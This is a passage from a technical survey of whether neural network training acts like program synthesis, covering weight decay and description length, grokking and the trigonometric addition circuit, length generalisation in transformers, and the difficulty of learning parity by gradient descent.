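where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The same holds for other common measures of weight size.

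One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with a given s has at most s non-zero weights. Removing units with no non-zero incoming weights leaves weight matrices with at most about s rows and columns each. Specifying the position of each non-zero weight then takes about log₂ s bits, and specifying its value takes only a few more. Adding a fixed program that simulates any network of this type gives a full description of about s × log₂ s bits. This description cannot be shorter than K, so s must be at least about K/log₂ K.

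The other half turns a program into a network by storing information in the positions of the non-zero weights. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a single non-zero weight has a million possible positions, so its position alone carries about 20 bits. Musat uses this method to write the shortest program for f into a large matrix that is mostly zero. A small set of other weights scans the matrix and copies the program into the network's memory, and a fixed part of the network then runs it. As the program grows, nearly all the non-zero weights are used to store it, and their number approaches K/log₂ K.

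The number of non-zero weights in the matrix in Musat's construction approaches K/log₂ K slowly as the program length K grows. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix has about 375,000 non-zero weights. At a billion bits, the matrix still has about three times as many as the formula gives.

The theorem lets us interpret weight decay as a form of data compression. If the multiple of s is suited to the complexity of the task, minimising the training loss plus that multiple compresses the data, in the limit, as much as minimising the loss plus K does, which is the minimum description length objective.

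Musat stresses that this holds only for the global optimum, the best possible setting of the weights, and does not cover the course of training. This limitation is serious because no algorithm, including gradient descent with weight decay, can reach the optimum in every case. If an algorithm could always find the smallest network for a string, we could use the network's size to compute a lower bound on K that grows with K. The contradiction that rules out computing K also rules out computing such a bound.

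Random weights don't seem to reproduce Solomonoff's universal prior either. Musat considers increasingly large looped networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network runs without ever printing anything. He leaves open whether the first case could still give a useful prior over programs. Mingard and colleagues found a closer match in ordinary networks, which have no loops, so the volume hypothesis may not carry over to networks that can run any program.

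Neither half of the proof covers ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. However, a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back is also running in a loop, and other researchers have proved that such models can simulate any Turing machine.

### Turing machines with continuous code

Musat and Jacot look for programs in neural networks. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) instead start with programs and construct a continuous space for them.

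A Turing machine's rules form a table. For each combination of internal state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal machine stores this table as a string of symbols, called the code, and looks up the relevant entries at each step. In the continuous version, each entry is a probability distribution over the possible symbols. Ordinary programs are the corners of the space of these distributions, where every entry is certain, and all other points are mixtures of programs. The loss measures how improbable the correct outputs are after a set number of steps. It changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient.

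*Programs as Singularities* describes the uncertainty as errors in reading the code. If the machine reads an entry 100 times, with a 1% chance of error each time, all the readings are correct only 37% of the time. If it reads the entry once, the reading is correct 99% of the time. An entry that it never reads can take any value without affecting the loss. The structure of a program therefore shapes the loss around it, including the flat directions that lower the learning coefficient.

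Clift and colleagues also note that the weights a Bayesian learner gives to different codes have the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system at a given temperature. The loss corresponds to energy, and more data to a lower temperature.

This construction shows how a discrete program can lie in a continuous space, at least for Turing machines. It does not identify the programs in a neural network's weights, and the comparison with physics applies to a Bayesian learner rather than to gradient descent.

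### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. The network never sees the program, so to predict well it has to infer from the symbols so far what kind of program is running.

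In principle, training a network on the outputs of random programs should produce Solomonoff's predictor. When training sequences come from many sources, the lowest possible log loss is achieved by the mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each occurs. If the sources are random programs, that mixture is the universal prior M. The team limited the programs' length, running time and output length, so the target was a computable approximation of M. The team calls it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent this target exactly and that training will find it.

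Most random programs do nothing interesting. Choosing instructions with unequal probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common, and the resulting prior is provably still universal under mild conditions.

Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also did better on other kinds of task. A separate test used sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for such data, and the largest transformers and LSTMs (an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory) matched it after training on the same kind of data. So a trained network can closely approximate Bayesian averaging over many sources. But the preference for short programs came from the training data, which the researchers generated from short programs. The results do not show that a network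 trained on photographs or text has this preference.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed distribution of programs with one that changes during training. Two transformers, a generator and a learner, start from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language with instructions for moving along a tape, changing its contents, looping, and reading and printing bytes. The learner trains on the programs' output. Neither trains on natural data.

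The generator earns a reward for a program whose output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have moved over roughly the second half of training so far. Outputs that the learner already predicts well barely change its weights, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions, so neither earns much. Rewarding outputs that were hard to predict failed, because a program can make any output harder to predict by adding random bytes. A penalty keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs.

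Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner, without further training, on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences. On most of these, though not DNA, its loss fell smoothly as the team used more computing. The rate of improvement was comparable to that of models trained directly on natural data, though the losses themselves were not necessarily similar. The team chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on samples of web text and DNA, so the training used a little information about natural data.

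The comparison with a fixed prior matters most for the hypothesis. When the team drew programs in the same language from a fixed, Solomonoff-style distribution, the loss on natural data fell much more slowly. Both set-ups could produce any computable pattern, so universality cannot explain the difference. Choosing programs to suit what the learner could learn next made the training data far more useful. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a more directed search for one compact data-generating program, judged by how well a network trained on its output does on later tasks.

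A network that comes very close to the ideal predictor may still lack its error guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected log loss, summed over a whole sequence, is within η bits of the ideal predictor's. If a source has weight w in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error on it is at most about log(1/w). The approximate predictor's limit is higher by about η/w, which can be enormous when w is small.

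Li and Teng construct a predictor that has a nearly perfect average loss but fails on a rare source. After an opening that is rare in the mixture but certain for that source, the predictor guesses at random for a long stretch. Suppose the opening has a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion, and η is a thousandth of a bit. The predictor can then guess at random for about a million symbols, yet its extra error averages only about η when sources appear in proportion to their weights. The theorem shows that a nearly perfect average loss is no evidence of good performance on a rare task, though it does not show that training produces such predictors. Doubling a task's share of the training data halves the maximum extra error on that task, which Li and Teng offer as a reason to generate data for important but rare tasks.

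### The objection from fixed size

Some critics reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction entirely. They point out that deep learning adjusts the weights of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through Turing machines or Boolean circuits of different lengths. Every candidate would then have the same length and running time, so a prior that favours short or fast programs would not favour any of them over the others.

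Defenders reply that they mean the program that training configures inside the fixed architecture, as engineers configure a gate array. This program can vary in size even though the architecture does not.

A preference for short programs can exist even when a network's size is fixed. Suppose a machine ignores everything after the end of a program, and we choose uniformly among all 100-bit strings. A given 20-bit program begins 2^80 of these strings, a share of 2^(−20), while a given 60-bit program has a share of only 2^(−60). Solomonoff's prior assigns these same weights. The unused bits of a string correspond to unused parameters in a network.

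This correspondence has been only partly proved for networks. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that a great many parameter settings make a wide network compute the same function as a narrow one, and Jacot used a pruning argument to show that a huge network can be equivalent to a small Boolean circuit. Both results define precisely what it means for a fixed network to contain a smaller program, so the objection fails as far as size is concerned.

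Running time limits the comparison between trained networks and short programs. An ordinary network performs the same number of steps for every input, and no more steps in sequence than its layers allow. A network with 100 layers cannot match a ten-line program that repeats an operation a million times unless there is a shortcut to the same result. Jacot himself expects small Boolean circuits to do worse than short programs on tasks where the running time far exceeds the length of the program. For a single pass through a network, "small Boolean circuit" is therefore a better description of what training might favour than "short program".

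### The objection from local search

Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program that fits the data, whereas gradient descent keeps only one setting of the weights at a time. Gradient descent can reach a program only if a path of small improvements leads there from a random starting point, so it may never find a simple program that fits perfectly. Critics conclude that the two kinds of learning are too different for one to explain the other.

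The experiments comparing gradient descent with random sampling give this objection mixed support, and none tested whether either method finds short programs. The theorems of Jacot and Musat do not resolve this objection, because they describe the best solution and not how training might reach it.

Defenders of this view treat how training finds short programs as the main open problem. Because networks learn successfully with many different optimisers, step sizes and regularisers, they infer that these details matter less than the map from parameters to functions. The usual losses are convex in the network's outputs, so the loss should keep falling along a path that moves the outputs fairly directly towards the correct ones. Perhaps the map provides such paths between programs that share parts, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program piece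 by piece, without searching through all the alternatives as Levin search does. But nobody has yet defined what it means for two programs to be neighbours in weight space, so the proposal does not yet make a testable prediction.

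## Algorithms and heuristics found inside trained networks

If training finds programs, a network that generalises should contain one. Researchers can look for it by examining the internal computations of small networks, or by testing networks on inputs unlike their training examples. They have had their clearest success so far with networks that learned to add.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables. One table gave the results of division modulo 97, where only remainders after division by 97 matter. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the table's entries.

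A network with about 400,000 weights, trained on half the table, fitted its examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

The delay before networks generalised was small with plenty of data but grew quickly as the data shrank. When a network was trained on 25% to 30% of a table of combined permutations, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Adding weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to the training. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised their training data but did not generalise, even with 95% of the table.

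### An addition algorithm made of waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for adding numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its algorithm places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 360° × k × a/113.

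1. The first layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, at several frequencies.
2. The middle layers combine these with school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives the angle of a + b, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes the cosine of the angle of a + b − c and adds up the results over the frequencies. The cosine is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise.

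Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the correct answer is 2. With two frequencies, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but by only 0.38. Together they give it a lead of 1.6, because they give high scores to different wrong answers. Modulo 113, the frequency k = 1 alone would put the correct answer less than 0.002 ahead of its neighbours. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

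Nanda and colleagues tested this reading by altering the network. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights alone.

Throughout training, they also measured how well the network would perform with only the five frequencies and without them. The network memorised the examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. The trigonometric circuit then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while test performance stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed most of the memorised solution.

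Other networks use variants of this method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that found two algorithms in different transformers, the "clock" described above and the less familiar "pizza". According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned to add pictures of numbers used the same trigonometric identities.

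*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hidden units of a two-layer network together compute modular addition. Each unit settles on one frequency, usually the one that was strongest and best aligned in its random starting weights. Each unit's signal is noisy, but the units' waves are evenly shifted relative to one another, so the errors cancel as in a majority vote.

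The circular arrangement isn't universal, however. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied a transformer with 11,856 weights on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The transformer grokked several tasks without arranging the digits in a clean circle.

### Why weight decay might favour the algorithm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, ask why training would replace a solution that already fits every example. As with the logistic loss, larger scores for the correct answers keep lowering the loss after a perfect fit, so gradient descent enlarges the weights while weight decay shrinks them. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. When two circuits fit the examples, training can lower both the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.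 Grokking occurs if the circuit that generalises is more efficient but slower to learn.

A memorising circuit must store each additional example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that adds correctly needs no change. As a simplified illustration, suppose that memorising requires 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the addition algorithm requires 200 units in total. Weight decay then penalises the algorithm less than memorising once the training set exceeds 2,000 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical dataset size stays at 2,000.

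Varma and colleagues confirmed that, as the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that used the trigonometric algorithm did not. They then took networks that had learned the complete addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was almost the same for all the strengths of weight decay they tried. Of 200 new networks trained near the critical size, at least 6 ended with intermediate test accuracy, which the theory allows but does not require.

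Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account because the networks stopped using the algorithm even though it still fitted every remaining example. It also counts against the idea that training always favours algorithms over lookup tables. Training seems to favour whichever is more efficient for the given data, much as minimum description length favours a list of three values over a cubic that takes more bits to specify.

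### Grokking without an algorithm, or without weight decay

A delayed jump in test accuracy, known as grokking, does not by itself show that a network has found an algorithm. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) produces such a delay in a model with only two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. From starting weights (−1, 1), gradient descent soon reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), which adds correctly. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. In these models the delay comes from slow movement among perfect fits, without any new circuit forming.

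Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to grok without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step example used no weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction while their weights grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues say their account is incomplete for this reason. They suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours the efficient circuit, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower.

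Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how weight size affects grokking. They measured the overall weight size at which a network normally groks, then held other networks at fixed sizes between 0.85 and 1.15 times that value throughout training. The networks grokked at all of these sizes, but the delay grew exponentially with weight size, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. Weight size therefore controlled the speed of grokking in these networks without setting a threshold for it. Layer normalisation altered the effect, so weight size may matter less in many modern architectures.

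Whether a network generalises can also depend on its learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that followed the true gradient grokked modular addition. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random weights, fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. The two groups also differed in how much weight remained in directions that barely affected the training outputs. This fits the idea that weight decay has to clear those directions before a network can generalise.

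Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe the delay in grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how quickly transformers of many sizes fitted random labels and how quickly they learned modular division. By their estimate of 0.785 bits per weight, a model with about 55,000 weights could memorise half the division table modulo 113. Yet somewhat larger models generalised without any delay, because small models memorise slowly. Models grokked consistently only at sizes where memorising was at least about as fast as generalising. The match was not exact, but their fitted curves correctly predicted that no model size they tried would grok consistently for primes of 197 and 199.

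Other accounts focus on what the network represents or which examples it sees. In one account, a network first fits its examples while its internal features barely change, then starts learning useful features. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that features changed continuously in their transformers, which does not fit a clean switch between the two stages. Moving the layer normalisation greatly changed how fast the transformers grokked, but every version that generalised reached a periodic solution. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) argues that a network imitates nearby training pairs, so the pairs have to cover the table closely enough.

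Ootani's results support the importance of coverage. His model learned a four-number task modulo 7 from about 10% of the possible inputs, while a similar task modulo 10 took 20% to 40%. The results also show that single runs can be unreliable. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters tiny rounding errors, reversed the outcome of 49 of 300 runs without detectably changing the overall success rate. Three dramatic effects from his early runs disappeared when he repeated the experiments with more random starting points.

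Even when weight decay produces an algorithm, small weights do not guarantee a short program. The algorithm for addition modulo 113 can use any of 56 equivalent frequencies. Using fewer frequencies makes its description shorter, but *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that continued weight decay spreads the computation over more of them. This happens because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is lower when several small weights replace a large one. For example, one weight of 1 has a square of 1, while two weights of 0.5 that do the same job have squares that add up to 0.5.

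### Longer inputs than the training examples

All the grokking tests used inputs from the same finite table as the training examples. A harder test is length generalisation, in which a network must handle inputs longer than any it trained on. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a network that has learned separate tricks for three-digit and four-digit sums will fail at ten digits.

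In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs than those it was trained on if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions match what a transformer's layers can easily do, such as comparing every position with every other and combining the values at the positions that match. Their version, RASP-L, excludes most arithmetic on positions, which is hard for transformers to learn.

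Copying a string illustrates the rule. If every symbol in the string is different, a program can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and output the symbol that followed it. This takes a few instructions and works at any length. If symbols repeat, there may be many earlier occurrences, so the program would have to track exact positions.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Works on longer inputs? |
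|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes |
| Copying, all symbols different | Yes | Yes |
| Copying, repeated symbols | No | No |
| Parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) | No | No |
| Addition in the usual notation | No | No |

Changing a task's format can make a short program possible. Zhou and colleagues had the network write the answer's last digit first and added markers that paired corresponding digits, and its addition then generalised much better to longer numbers. Reversing the order makes each carry available when needed, and the markers remove the need to calculate positions.

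These results support the view that transformers learn programs, but the programs are short in a language built around the architecture. Parity takes one line in an ordinary programming language, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, yet the networks failed on it. The conjecture is hard to refute for a particular task, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Xinting Huang and colleagues define an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer, by a stated measure, that fits all inputs up to a given length. They prove that, once the training inputs are long enough, this learner generalises to longer ones on every task that a counting version of RASP can express. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), Chen, Ma and Li study how long the training inputs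 must be for a learner that returns the simplest fitting program. If the true rule is a machine with n internal states and no other memory, all inputs up to length 2n − 2 are enough, which means length 18 for a ten-state machine. For the richer class of context-free grammars, there is no computable upper bound on the length required. Neither result shows that gradient descent behaves like these idealised learners.

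### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Large language models can add without having been trained specifically for it, but their methods look less tidy than those of networks that were. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, solve short arithmetic problems. They found a small set of important units, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of matching answers. For 47 + 38, one unit might favour results between 80 and 90 and another results ending in 5, which together select 85.

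Together, these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and they were already the main source of correct answers early in training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then seem to add by combining angles, much as small networks trained on modular addition do.

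The two descriptions are more similar than they seem. A wave that repeats every ten numbers favours answers with the right last digit, as does one of Nikankin's heuristics. The modular-addition circuit also adds up weak signals, none of which would be reliable alone. It is an algorithm because the signals follow one rule that covers every pair of numbers. Nobody has shown that the heuristics in language models follow such a rule.

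In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar mixture in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another, then combines the two to get 95. The part that handles a 6 plus a 9 also becomes active in quite different contexts, such as when the model predicts a year in a list of journal citations. The model doesn't use the method taught in schools, but it does reuse its parts in the way the program-synthesis hypothesis predicts.

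### Orbits without Newton

A network can predict well without having learned the laws behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) developed an inductive-bias probe to test whether a model has learned those laws. They briefly train an already trained model on small new datasets whose outputs depend on a proposed underlying state, then examine how it extends the pattern. If the model has learned that state, it should treat inputs that share the same state alike.

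Researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. An automated search for the formula that best matched the predictions found formulas that made little physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. General-purpose language models also failed to recover the law from a few known forces given in the prompt.

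This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general theory, but weaker evidence against the idea that networks learn programs. A planet's orbit around a star is an ellipse, so a model can predict it by fitting an ellipse, without calculating any force. That method is also a short program, and nothing in the training task favoured one based on Newton's laws.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this reading. Its transformers learned to fit ellipses when they were trained to predict continuous positions from slightly noisy inputs. When they could use only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of force instead. The same data therefore led to different methods, depending on what the architecture made easy.

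### When nobody can read the program

Researchers have not found anything as clear as the addition circuit in most large networks. Defenders of the program-synthesis hypothesis reply that a network can have structure that researchers cannot yet read. They cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip running video games. Disabling single transistors showed that some were essential for only one game, but this explained very little about how the games worked. The chip was running programs, but looking at individual transistors did not reveal how those programs were organised. A network's algorithm could likewise be spread across many units in a form that current methods miss.

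The reply is reasonable, but on its own it could explain away any failure to find a program. The hypothesis is testable only if it has consequences that can be checked without reading the program. If a network builds its answers from reusable steps, damaging one step should affect its answers on all the inputs that rely on that step. A description of the network's method should also lengthen much more slowly than the number of cases it handles grows.

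The hypothesis would be doubtful if researchers found that, in networks that generalise well, each part serves its own small group of inputs, the description grows in proportion to the number of cases, and accuracy in each region comes only from training examples in that region. The arithmetic heuristics are less specialised than this. A unit that favours results ending in 5 helps with about a tenth of all sums, including many that the model has never seen.

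## Which algorithms gradient descent can find at a feasible cost

Even when a compact algorithm explains the data, training may fail to find it. For training to succeed, a short program for the rule must exist, the network must be able to represent it, and gradient descent must reach the right weights in a feasible number of steps. The theorems that link small weights to short programs cover only the first two conditions. To study the third, theorists often use parity, a problem for which a short program and a small network clearly exist.

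### A short program that is hard to find

In the parity problem, each input is a string of n random bits, and only k of the positions matter. The label depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The learner has to work out from labelled strings which positions matter.

With inputs of n = 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions and about 10^10 possible sets of ten. A program for the parity of ten bits only has to specify the set, which takes about 33 bits, and count the 1s in those positions. In principle, a few dozen labelled examples are usually enough to identify the set, because each label rules out about half of the sets that remain. A small network can also represent the rule. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that one hidden layer of k ReLU units is enough for the parity of k bits.

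Finding the hidden positions is difficult because a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the hidden bits. Suppose the hidden positions are 1 to 10 and a learner guesses 1 to 9 and 11. Multiplying the parity of the guessed bits by the label cancels the nine shared bits and leaves the product of bits 10 and 11, which is +1 half the time. The guess therefore agrees with the label half the time, just like a guess that shares no positions with the right set.

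Gradient descent does not guess whole sets, but it has a similar problem. Consider a single ReLU unit with 51 inputs and all its weights set to 1. It is active when the +1s outnumber the −1s. With a loss that falls as the output agrees more with the label, the gradient for each weight is, up to sign, the average of

label × that weight's input × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0)

For a hidden position, the input cancels one factor of the label and leaves the parity of k − 1 bits. For any other position, it adds a factor and gives the parity of k + 1 bits. Both parities are almost unrelated to whether the +1s are in the majority, but the shorter one is slightly more closely related. The formulas that Barak and colleagues use give these values:

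| Hidden bits | Gradient at a hidden position | Gradient elsewhere | Examples needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 900,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | about 10^12 |

The last column follows from the rule that the random error in an average of N examples is about 1/√N. This unit's gradient contains the answer, but with ten hidden bits a learner would need about a trillion examples to distinguish it from the random error.

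### The statistical-query bound

A different network might have a clearer gradient, so theorists look for a limit that applies to every network. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, a learner works from averages instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole data distribution, with an error of up to τ.

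The limit follows from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. If the true parity is not one of them, the learner may receive the same answer that random labels would have given, and it rules out only those 1/τ² sets. Finding the right set with T queries therefore requires

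T/τ² ≥ a constant × n^k

when k is fixed and n grows. With τ = 0.01, each query can rule out at most 10,000 sets. For ten hidden bits out of 50, that means about a million queries, and for ten out of 1,000 it means about 10^19.

Each step of gradient descent amounts to one query per weight, so a network with a million weights makes a million queries per step. At that rate, the bound is no obstacle at n = 50, but at n = 1,000 it requires more than 10^13 steps. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture.

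The bound assumes uniformly random inputs and a learner that sees only inexact averages. It doesn't apply to a learner that can use individual examples. Such a learner can treat each example as an equation in which the hidden positions are the unknowns, then solve the simultaneous equations by Gaussian elimination. With 50 bits, this takes slightly more than 50 examples and roughly 50³, or 125,000, operations. But Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the labels is wrong. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe noisy parities require about n^k steps by any method, to within a constant factor in the exponent, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this.

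### Progress beneath a flat loss

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities with up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. They varied the batch size, the loss and the distribution of the starting weights. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs found the parity within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose quickly.

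The network does not seem to have found the answer by random search, although a curve like this suggests it did. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some of the team's million runs should have succeeded early, but none did. Extra width also stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain point, whereas a random search should keep getting faster as it searches more places at once. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on the order of the examples.

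The team analysed a simplified network that divides the input into k blocks, each containing one hidden bit. It takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the sums together. With exact gradients, only the weights on the hidden bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, each of these weights equals 1/(1 − t) at time t. The table shows the approximate accuracy with 100 bits per block.

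| Time | Weights on hidden bits | Other weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 100% |

Halfway through, the weights on the hidden bits have already doubled, but the other 99 bits in each block still mask their effect. Barak and colleagues also found signs of gradual progress in ordinary networks. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight from its starting value grew in a way that distinguished these networks from ones trained on random labels.

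This progress still takes a lot of computation. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k and was higher on larger problems. The team's theorem for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of at least about n^k examples, which is more than six million for four hidden bits out of 50. Gradient descent comes close to the limit for learners that use averages, but for parity, even a learner at that limit needs nearly as much computation as trying every set of k bits.

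### Networks built to run another learner

A theorem in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) seems to contradict all this. If some algorithm can learn a kind of function in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent can too, on a suitable network of polynomial size. Gaussian elimination learns parity, so the theorem covers parity with any number of hidden bits.

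The proof chooses starting weights that make the network effectively a computer. Some weights form circuits that run the chosen algorithm, and the design prevents gradient descent from changing them. Other weights serve as memory, and the circuits control the gradients so that each update writes the intended value. The network updates only on examples it labels incorrectly, so the construction uses random bits to keep those examples from being a skewed sample.

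The statistical-query bound does not apply because this network trains on one example at a time, and a single example's gradient can contain the whole example. Abbe and Sandon also prove that with large batches and slightly noisy updates, gradient descent fails on parities that may depend on any number of bits. For large enough n, its accuracy stays almost exactly at one half even after 2^(n/10) steps, whatever the starting weights.

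*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) found that the power of gradient descent depends on batch size relative to numerical precision. One example changes an average over b examples by about 1/b. If gradients are recorded more finely than that, a learner can count how many examples in each batch begin with a certain string of bits, and lengthen the string until only one example matches. Gradient descent can then emulate any algorithm that learns from individual examples. If gradients are rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, this emulation works for batches of fewer than 128 examples. With batches larger than about a million examples times a logarithmic factor, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner. Its power between these sizes is unknown.

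The theorem shows much less than it seems to, because the special starting weights already contain a method for finding the hidden set, though not the set itself. Whoever builds them for parity must already know Gaussian elimination, and the network's inductive bias is that of the algorithm it emulates. The construction can also run a general-purpose learner that covers every problem solvable within a chosen time limit, but such a learner would presumably have to try many algorithms, as Levin search does. Abbe and colleagues say that their constructions look nothing like current deep learning and do not explain its success. They add that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no single network can learn every efficiently learnable function. So the theorem rules out a general proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity, but gives no reason to expect an ordinary network with random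 starting weights to learn it.

### One term at a time

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identify a kind of function that more regular networks can learn in polynomial time. A simple example with ten hidden bits, again written as +1 or −1, is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

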